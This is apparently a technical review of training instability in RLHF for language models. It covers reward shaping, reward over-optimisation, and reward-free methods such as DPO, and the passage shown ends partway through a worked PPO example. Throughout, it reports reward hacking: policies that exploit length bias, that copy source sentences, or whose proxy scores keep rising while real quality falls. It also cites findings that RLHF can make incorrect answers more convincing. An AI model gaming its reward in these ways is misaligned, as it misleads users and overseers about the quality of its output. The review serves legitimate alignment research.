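# Reward shaping and training instability in reinforcement learning for language models, and the turn to reward-free preference methods

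## How a language model is trained on preferences, and what "unstable" means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. In its classical form, developers collect the comparisons, fit a second network that predicts them and gives any answer a score, and then adjust the language model by trial and error to raise its answers' scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT's release. RLHF also gained a reputation for being hard to run. The score is difficult to get right, and training against it can go wrong in several ways. Some developers respond by changing the score, which is called reward shaping, and others by changing the training algorithm. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) called RLHF "a complex and often unstable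 procedure" and proposed a method, DPO, that uses neither the scoring network nor reinforcement learning.

### From imitation to preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Training on web text makes it good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. Lambert shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with senators, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through RLHF and related training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

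The first step in correcting the model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good responses to prompts and the model trains to imitate them. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is now the policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose recipe many later teams followed. Imitation is limited because good demonstrations are expensive and many requests have no single correct response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

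The next stage therefore collects preference pairs rather than numerical scores. Each pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label marking which one a person preferred. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early application of the method to large pretrained language models. It found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores, while on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy, and even an excellent predictor of preferences will disagree with many of them.

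A reward model turns the pairs into a score. Developers usually build it from a language model, replacing the final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, supplies the link between scores and labels. It assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

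P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score and σ the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response. A score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels actually collected become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs, of

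loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

A pair in the right order with a gap of 1 contributes 0.31 to this average, a tie contributes 0.69, and a pair in the wrong order with the same gap contributes 1.31. Training therefore pushes the model to change most on pairs it has in the wrong order.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and the amount added can even differ between prompts. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, subtracting a constant so that the human demonstrations had an average score of zero.

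### Reinforcement learning against the score

In the last stage the policy generates responses to further prompts (31,000 in the case of InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. Maximising the score alone would be unwise, because the reward model is an estimate that developers fitted to a limited range of responses. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for departing from a reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model:

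maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here, it is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. In practice, the training program subtracts β times this logarithm from each response's reward. With β at 0.1, a response that the policy has made 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model loses about 0.3 points. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score is usually given at the end of the response, while the penalty is applied to each token.

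Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid, and to preserve some variety in the responses. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) also gives the first reason. In the Ziegler experiments on writing style, the labellers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Rafailov and colleagues set out the exact solution of the objective, which shows how much β matters. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(r/β). If one response scores a point higher than another, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds in its favor by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A one-point error in the reward model changes the odds by the same factor. Computing this solution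 directly would require a sum over every possible response, which takes too much computation to be practical, so developers approach it by sampling.

The usual algorithm for doing so is proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017. PPO samples a batch of responses and estimates the advantage of each choice, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. It then makes choices with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities to limit how much one update can change the policy. The expected outcome comes from a critic, a second trained network that predicts the remaining reward at each token.

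PPO thus keeps four networks in memory. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists two that change during training, the policy and the critic, and two that stay frozen, the reference model and the reward model. If all four are the same size, together they are about four times the size of the policy alone, a burden that *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the "Four-Model Bottleneck". Developers can reduce it. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, and *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a scheme that loads one full model and represents the other three as small sets of additional weights. A method can demand a lot of memory and engineering without being unstable, although critics of RLHF tend to make both complaints together.

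### Three meanings of "unstable"

In the plainest sense, training is unstable when it diverges or collapses. The updates become erratic, and reward or output quality drops suddenly and does not recover. Noise in the updates is one cause. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt score 9 and 10. Without an estimate of the expected score, the algorithm treats both as successes and makes whichever one it sampled more likely. With an expected score of 9.5 as a baseline, it makes the first less likely and the second more likely. Rafailov and colleagues trace the instability of PPO-like algorithms to this noise. A baseline that depends only on the prompt does not change which policy is best, but omitting it can give the updates high variance, and a critic that supplies it "can also be difficult to optimize". A critic can also protect against instability, since *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that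 methods without one were less stable than PPO in its experiments.

The reward model's scores can also cause instability. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* attributes the instability that earlier teams met with PPO to large swings in the average and range of these scores. Supervised training can be unstable too. Ouyang and colleagues kept to small reward models partly because training one with 175 billion parameters on labelled pairs, which is ordinary supervised training, "could be unstable".

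"Unstable" can also mean that results depend heavily on settings and chance, even when every run proceeds smoothly. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL divergences from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they replaced the fixed β with a controller that raised it when the divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell short, by at most 2% a step. They also left the error bars off one set of human evaluations, explaining that they had no estimate of the largest source of variance, the randomness across training runs. Yang's *Lecture 7*, the post-training lecture of a Stanford course on language processing, lists sensitivity to hyperparameters (the settings that developers choose before training) among the difficulties of PPO. This sensitivity also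 weakens experiments that compare methods, since a poor result for PPO may be due to too little tuning.

Another problem is reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. The optimiser works as designed but is given the wrong target. Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of positive sentiment as the reward, and they note that maximising it without the KL constraint would make the policy's text incoherent. In a subtler case, their summarisation models, trained on 60,000 comparisons, mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred the results even to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. If so, the fault lay in the labels, and even a reward model that fitted them perfectly would have reproduced it.

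The literature often treats these problems as one, although a remedy for one may not fix the others. Liu and colleagues write that maximising the learned reward directly can lead to "unstable training and undesirable behavior", and they present the KL penalty as the remedy for both. This is partly right, since a policy that stays near its starting point has less room to go wrong. But in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, a fixed β restrained the policy, yet runs with different seeds still gave different results. Clipping steadies the updates, but the policy may still learn to maximise a faulty score. A more accurate reward model does not by itself reduce sampling noise.

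The symptoms also differ. A collapse usually shows in the training curves. With over-optimisation the curve looks healthy, so detecting it requires a comparison with human judgement or some other independent measure. Sensitivity to seeds shows only when training is repeated with a different seed.

Under this classification, the case that Rafailov and colleagues made against RLHF is narrower than the word "unstable" suggests. Their technical diagnosis is about noisy updates, which fall under divergence. Their claim that DPO needs no significant hyperparameter tuning is about sensitivity to settings. They made no claim about over-optimisation, but listed it as an open question for their own method and wondered whether it explained a slight decline in one of their dialogue results.

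### What "reward-free" means

DPO and its relatives train the policy on preference pairs with a supervised-style loss. They are called reward-free methods because they need no separate reward model, critic or reinforcement-learning loop. The name is convenient but slightly misleading, because these methods still have an implicit reward.

The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective shows why. It gives the best policy for a given reward, and it can also be solved for the reward that would make a given policy the best one. That implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. If β is again 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of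 the other, the implied reward gap is about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that people prefer the first.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward compatible with the Bradley–Terry model, up to the prompt-only term that preference data cannot determine. This is why their paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". DPO discards the separate reward network and the reinforcement learning procedure, but it keeps the human labels, the reference model and the assumption about how scores relate to preferences. Any bias in the labels passes into the implied reward just as it would into an explicit one.

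Researchers have responded to this instability in three ways. Some keep reinforcement learning but reshape the reward by adding terms to the score or transforming it, because they think the reward signal is the main problem. Others keep reinforcement learning but fix problems in PPO or replace it with a simpler algorithm. A third group uses DPO and similar methods, which remove both the reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop.

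They disagree on four empirical questions. The first is which approach produces the better model when developers tune both with equal care. The second is whether over-optimisation and collapse still occur without a separate reward model. The third is whether reinforcement learning for language models is still unstable now that developers also use it with verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a unit test or a known answer instead of a learned model. The fourth is whether instability drove developers to reward-free methods more than cost and convenience did.

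## View one: keep reinforcement learning and reshape the reward

Researchers who reshape the reward usually keep the preference data and the algorithm unchanged. The reward may be hard for the optimiser to learn from, or it may not reflect which responses are good, and these two problems need different fixes.

### Why a reward for text is hard to design

Early work on summarisation often relied on ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE is easy to compute, but it can give a high score to a summary that gets a fact wrong and a low score to a good paraphrase. A reward model learns from people's choices, so it can reflect qualities that a word count misses, but its scores are harder to interpret.

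The Bradley–Terry model leaves the zero point arbitrary for each prompt, so a score of 3 may mark an excellent response to one prompt and a poor response to another. This is harmless when training depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, but a fixed ceiling or threshold will be strict for some prompts and lax for others.

The spacing of the scores causes a further problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a reward model used to pick out the good response only has to put responses in the right order. Any monotonic (order-preserving) transformation of its scores would work equally well. In reinforcement learning the spacing matters too, because the best policy under the KL-regularised objective depends on the size of every gap between scores.

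*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model assigns one response a 99% chance of beating a reference response and another a 99.9% chance. Their scores differ by 2.3, and with β at 1 the best policy multiplies the odds in favour of the second by about 10. If the reference response is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference between the two. Going from 50% to 90%, which a person would notice, adds slightly less, 2.2 points. A learned reward model probably cannot reliably tell 99% from 99.9%, so the policy changes most in response to noise at the top of the reward model's range.

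Reward models also pick up features that merely accompany quality, of which length is the best documented. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama models of 7 billion parameters with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to open questions), Stack (technical questions with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (synthetic dialogue). Average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To isolate the effect of length, they sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the models before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT, reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 points, or 2% of that gain, at equal length. The share of the gain that remained at equal length was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting model already wrote close to the length limit.

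They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models acting as simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for PPO with the learned reward. On the other two datasets, the formula matched the reward model or beat it by one percentage point. Any bias these annotators have towards long answers does not explain the whole result. Choosing the longest of eight SFT responses gave an average of 141 tokens on WebGPT and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive text to reach the target.

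The reward model's scores on WebGPT had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the training pairs by length to remove this bias brought the correlation to −0.13, but accuracy on held-out preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model seems to have learned mostly length from that dataset.

### Measuring over-optimisation

The damage from a flawed reward depends on how far training pushes the policy towards it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this relationship in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against each proxy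 and tracked both the gold and proxy scores. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the law

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and R is the gain over the starting policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty.

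With α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the slope of the curve, α − β − β log d, reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 2.33. The gold score therefore peaks at d ≈ 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106, with a gain of 3.1. At d = 20 the gain is down to 2.0, and beyond d = 28 the policy is worse than when it started. A more robust reward model with β = 0.25 would move the peak to d ≈ 20 and raise the gain there to 5.0. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies helped in this way, because β fell smoothly as proxy size increased while α hardly changed.

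More preference data also helped, but proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Over-optimisation also occurred without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. The gold score then followed a different law, d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

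They attribute most of the decline in the gold score to extrapolation, in which the proxy scores responses unlike any it was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy then keeps rewarding length even where longer answers are no longer better. Noise alone would not explain the decline. If the proxy equalled the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, optimizing it would waste some effort, but the gold score would still rise whenever the proxy score did.

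The KL penalty did not solve the problem in their experiments. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so its effect resembled stopping early. They warned that this finding might depend on their settings. They also acknowledged that their design leaves out errors in human labels, because it defines the gold model as correct.

Later work supports the rise and fall more clearly than it supports the formula. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025, since revised), Fu, Zhao and colleagues saw the pattern when using DeepSeek-V3, a separate language model, to judge quality. They plotted it against training examples instead of KL divergence, and one of the four base models showed no clear decline. Their literature review adds qualifications. Kwa and colleagues (2024) showed that a KL penalty can fail when the reward model's errors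 are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough. Combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation, but the models may share errors. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that RLHF can make incorrect responses more convincing to people, the kind of failure that a gold reward model cannot reveal. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) still describe over-optimisation as a critical challenge in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*.

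### Shaping that keeps the best policy

The oldest argument for reward shaping assumes that the reward is correct but arrives too late. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that RLHF scores a response only at its end, which can make the learning signal weak. If a response of 300 tokens scores 4, the score does not show which tokens deserve credit. Extra rewards along the way could help, but they may also change which policy is best. For example, an agent that earns a point for each step towards a goal, and loses nothing for stepping back, can collect points for ever by moving back and forth without reaching the goal.

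Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards without a particular structure, which now has the name potential-based shaping. The developer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that gives every state a number. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Whenever the policy moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

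F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a response of T tokens add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When the shaping terms are summed over a response, all the intermediate potentials cancel. If every finished response has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. Every response to that prompt gains or loses the same amount, so the differences between responses don't change, and neither does the best policy, with or without a KL penalty. The same cancellation occurs when γ is below 1 and the terms are discounted before they are summed.

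The agent in the earlier example can no longer gain reward by walking back and forth, since each retreat subtracts what it gained on the advance. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the potential to a topographic map that guides the agent towards the peaks of the reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proved that, unless the developer knows more about the task, the only safe changes besides potential-based shaping are multiplying the reward by a positive constant and adding a fixed amount.

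Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this idea to language models. When a reward model scores a response, it computes attention weights that determine how much each token contributes to the score. Their method, Attention Based Credit, divides the score among the tokens in proportion to these weights. If a three-token response scores 6 and its tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they receive 3, 1.8 and 1.2.

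Chan and colleagues use the final score, multiplied by the attention accumulated so far, as the potential, and prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged. This potential does not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because partway through a response the final score depends on tokens that the policy has yet to write. Their conclusion still holds for the version in their experiments, because the token rewards for each response add up to its original score.

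They tested the method on film reviews with GPT-2, on summaries with a 6-billion-parameter model and on dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model. On the reviews, it matched ordinary PPO's best reward in fewer than half the steps. They also made the reward sparser by forcing the reviews to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens. Ordinary PPO then became increasingly unstable and often lost a good policy it had already found, while every run with token-level rewards remained stable. They did not search widely for better PPO settings, so some of those failures may have been avoidable.

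Much of the benefit may come from spreading the reward out. In the dialogue task, the average reward during training was 5.78 for ordinary PPO, 6.44 when Chan and colleagues divided the score equally among tokens and 6.55 when they used attention weights. Equal division therefore accounts for about 86% of the improvement. On the reviews, however, equal division did worse than ordinary PPO. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that because attention weights are never negative, the good and bad parts of a response receive rewards of the same sign. *SCAR* (2025) criticises attention weights as a heuristic measure of importance and replaces them with Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each segment of text with its average marginal contribution.

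These methods address divergence but not over-optimisation. By design, the new reward has the same best policy as the old one, so that policy still exploits any errors it exploited in the reward model. Reaching it faster could worsen over-optimisation, as Chan and colleagues recognise. They saw no more over-optimisation than with ordinary PPO, but they had not explored the question fully. A judge model preferred their method's dialogue responses to those of ordinary PPO 69% of the time, which suggests that training had not yet reached the point where over-optimisation does harm.

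### Shaping that moves the target

Preserving the best policy is desirable only when the reward is right. If a reward model gives its highest scores to nonsense, a method that preserves the best policy still trains the language model to produce nonsense. Most shaping for language models therefore aims to make a different policy best, either by transforming the final score or by adding a penalty that depends on the finished response. Neither change fits the potential-based form.

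Some designers choose this deliberately. *AtlasVA* (2026) trains vision-language agents and adds two terms to their sparse reward: the change in a potential that reflects the distance to the goal, and a fixed penalty for entering a dangerous area. Its developers made the penalty "intentionally non-potential-based" so that the agent would give up a hazardous shortcut even when the original reward favours it.

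The mildest change to a reward-model score is to standardise it by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. Subtracting a constant does not affect the best policy, and dividing by the standard deviation affects it in the same way as multiplying the KL penalty by the standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 4, a penalty weight of 0.01 on the standardised score is equivalent to 0.04 on the original one. Standardising keeps the penalty and the size of the updates in proportion as scores drift, without changing the order or relative spacing of responses. Singhal and colleagues found that it reduced average length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no loss in judged quality. On RLCD, however, the standardised version's responses won only 41% of comparisons with standard PPO's.

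To counter the length bias directly, Singhal and colleagues added a penalty term, (1 − length/N) × σ, to the score, where N is a maximum length and σ a running standard deviation of the rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward then failed to rise during training. This would be expected if the reward model had learned little apart from length, since cancelling length would leave the policy little to improve. On RLCD, the average length fell from 94 tokens to 72, but the responses won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO. Tripling the KL penalty also shortened WebGPT responses, to 120 tokens, and lowered their win rate to 45%. None of the interventions brought length fully back to the SFT model's level.

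Wang and colleagues derived their transformation from a definition of the goal. They count a response as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want a policy that produces good responses more often while staying close to the reference model. In the target policy, each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times a power of its chance of being good. The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective has this form when the reward is the logarithm of that chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives

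u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of the reference response and σ is again the logistic function. Any constant that the reward model adds for a particular prompt appears in both scores and cancels. Well below the reference, the new reward rises by almost a full point for each point of r. Well above it, the reward flattens out. In the earlier example, going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference now multiplies the odds by 1.01 instead of 10.

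The transformation also makes it possible to combine goals. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same total. With transformed scores and β at 1, the policy favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8, because adding logarithms corresponds to requiring that a response be good in both respects. The derivation assumes that people judge the two properties independently, given the prompt and response.

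Wang and colleagues tested the method with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model, using public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained each version at several strengths of the KL penalty so they could compare policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every distance, whether the judge was a larger reward model or a separate PaLM 2 model. It also reduced two behaviours that can raise the score without improving the answer: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a doctor or another professional. Centring the scores without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than the raw score. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller one, so it may share some of its biases, but the result is more persuasive because the PaLM 2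 judge agreed.

### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues propose a closely related method, Preference as Reward (PAR), which leaves out the logarithm:

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

PAR's reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the policy's response to one from the reference model. Suppose the reference response scores 2. A policy response that also scores 2 gets a reward of 0.50, one that scores 3 gets 0.73, one that scores 5 gets 0.95 and one that scores 8 gets 0.998. The first extra point adds 0.23 to the reward, while the last three together add less than 0.05. By default, PAR averages this reward over ten reference responses, although a single one worked about as well in the paper's tests.

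They justify the design with two principles. The reward should be bounded, because very large rewards make it harder for the critic to learn, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off, because high scores are the least reliable. Their own data support the second reason. The reward model's estimated preference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8, and less closely above that.

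The sigmoid rewards improvements to very poor responses less than the log-sigmoid does. Improving a response from four points below the reference to three below adds 0.97 to the transformed reward under Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid, but only 0.03 under PAR's sigmoid. This difference matters little when training starts from the reference model, since most responses then score close to the reference.

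The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, trained with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples. DeepSeek-V3 judged the final models on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares responses in pairs, and the score here is a length-corrected win rate against the SFT model. MT-Bench scores dialogue from 0 to 10.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
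| SFT model, before PPO | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| PPO, unshaped reward | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Standardised reward | 0.03 | 1.51 |
| Reward clipped to within one standard deviation of a running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid transform | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Reward rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |
| Average of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7 | 4.73 |
| Reward model with length separated out (ODIN) | 0.0 | 1.36 |
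| Reward model with regularised training | 0.0 | 1.45 |

By this point, the policy trained on the unshaped reward had failed completely. When a user asked for help with slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote of "celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". In another run, a user asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with that of a trip to Las Vegas, and the policy described beaches at length without comparing the prices. When Fu and colleagues extended training to a second pass, win rates fell for the two closest competing methods, min–max rescaling and WARM, while PAR's stayed high and fairly steady.

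They then trained four base models on a second dataset, with GPT-5-nano as judge. Without shaping, Gemma2-2B began to over-optimise after about 10,000 steps, and its win rate slowly declined. Gemma2-9B over-optimised and then collapsed after about 2,600 steps, when its reward dropped and its win rate fell to zero. Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly. PAR remained stable on all three, with a win rate above 60% on Llama. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with or without shaping. Two of the paper's authors also judged 200 examples from the PAR runs by hand. Their judgments gave win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano. This agreement supports using GPT-5-nano as judge, but the check covered only one base model, and the raters had a stake in the result.

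The gap between 70.8% and 0.1% is so wide partly because the main experiments used a KL penalty weight of only 0.005, which did little to constrain the unshaped run. In a separate test on the unshaped reward, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward-model score and improved the win rate, and capping the reward at a fixed value had a similar effect. The benchmark comparison includes no unshaped run with a stronger penalty, so it does not show how PAR compares with ordinary PPO when the penalty is well chosen.

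The other rows of the table give the same reason for doubt. Min–max rescaling does not level off at high scores, yet it came within four points of PAR. Dividing the reward by its range makes the KL penalty proportionally stronger, so if scores span 20 points, a weight of 0.005 acts like 0.1. Clipping bounds the reward at any given moment but still failed. A likely reason is that its ceiling follows the running mean, which rises with the policy's scores.

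Unlike a single larger penalty, PAR in effect strengthens the penalty as a response's score rises and becomes less trustworthy, while leaving responses near the reference easy to improve. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 at the reference score, so a penalty weight of 0.005 acts there like 0.02 on the original scale. Three points above the reference, the slope is 0.045 and the same weight acts like 0.11, and six points above, it acts like 2. Wang and colleagues' experiments with matched KL divergence are better evidence that a curve of this kind itself helps. But in Fu and colleagues' comparison, the log-sigmoid transform finished slightly below the SFT model on AlpacaEval, so the benefit evidently depends on the penalty and the reference value.

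The theoretical argument for PAR adds little because its bound is so loose. Fu and colleagues prove that if every token's reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted sum of rewards is at most 1/(1 − γ)², which is one million at their discount factor of 0.999. The intuition that bounding the reward limits this variance is still sound. PAR gives its reward once, at the end of the response, and a number between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. Leaving aside the KL terms, the critic's target is therefore much easier to learn than the general bound implies.

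Fu and colleagues report that PAR had a limited effect on peak performance, measured by the win rate of a run's best checkpoint. It does make training more reliable. An unshaped run typically reaches a good policy and then collapses, and the collapse can be sudden, so a developer can save the good policy only by testing checkpoints often. With PAR, the good period lasts longer and begins at about the time the training reward levels off, so developers can tell when to stop without repeated outside evaluations, which are expensive.

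### Does shaping add new loopholes?

Each term added to the reward is also another quantity that the policy can optimize while quality falls. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, policies trained with a reward for length alone and a KL penalty won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD. Without the penalty, responses grew much longer and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%, so the length reward was harmless only while the KL penalty kept the text sensible.

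Attempts to remove one flaw can also leave the policy free to exploit another. ODIN trains its reward model to separate length from quality and uses only the quality score. Yet in the Gemma2-2B comparison by Fu and colleagues, it produced the longest responses of any method, about four times as long as the SFT model's, and won none of the length-controlled comparisons. The weak KL penalty may partly explain this, but the result shows that a term aimed at length does not guarantee short responses.

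The objection has less force against transformations such as PAR. For a given reference score, a sigmoid never reverses the order of two responses and adds no new feature to optimize. It only reduces the gain from raising an already high score. However, it requires choosing a reference, and a poor choice does harm, as the fixed reference of zero did in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. If the reward model ranks a bad response above a good one, the transformed reward does too, and with enough training the policy may still find the bad one. Fu and colleagues saw this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, an algorithm that compares a group of responses to each prompt and needs no critic. Without shaping, the policy's win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. With PAR, it fell more slowly and ended near 62%.

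Correcting the order requires a better reward model. Miao and colleagues train one to discard information that does not help predict preferences. They find that over-optimised responses then stand out from ordinary ones in the model's internal representation, and they penalise responses that lie far from the SFT model's responses there. They argue that this leaves the policy more freedom than a KL penalty on every token, and report better results across several models and datasets. However, the penalty is again an added term, and it depends on bad responses being unusual. A bias that also appears in ordinary responses, such as a mild preference for length, might not trigger it.

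PAR helped most with algorithms that train a critic, PPO and a simpler relative called A2C. It helped less with GRPO, which doesn't train one, and on Qwen3-4B-Base the unshaped reward did slightly better, with a win rate of about 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues conclude that steadier training of the critic is an important source of PAR's benefit. If they are right, shaping partly compensates for a weakness in the algorithm, which developers could instead address by improving the critic or doing without one.

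## View two: keep reinforcement learning and repair or simplify the algorithm

PAR helped most where a critic had to learn from the score, which suggests working on the critic directly. Some researchers keep PPO and look for settings and implementation details that make it reliable. Others argue that language models need few of PPO's components, so they drop the critic and often the clipping. Both groups generally leave the reward model unchanged.

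### One PPO update, step by step

A single 200-token response is enough to show how PPO works and where it fails. The settings in this example come from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced OpenAI's early RLHF work on summarising Reddit posts.

The policy first samples responses to a batch of prompts, and the training program records the probability of each token it chose. If a response reaches the length limit before it finishes, the reward model can't score it properly. The model learns to score a response only at the token that marks its end, so its output at any other position isn't a valid score. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the outputs for most tokens lay between about −7 and −2, while the finished response scored 0.65. Their program therefore gives every unfinished response a fixed score of −1.

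Response length is the metric to watch at this stage. If it climbs towards the limit, the policy may have stopped ending its responses, and the cause can be a simple bug. Many programs use the same token to mark the end of a response and to pad the responses in a batch to equal length. If supervised fine-tuning ignores that token to skip padding, the model never learns to end its responses.

The reward model gives the finished response one score, say 2.0, which goes to the last token, token 200. The KL penalty applies at every token. If each token is about 5% more probable under the policy than under the reference model, the log of the probability ratio is about 0.05. With β at 0.05, each token loses 0.0025 points and the whole response loses 0.5. The rewards are then 199 tiny negative numbers followed by one of nearly 2.

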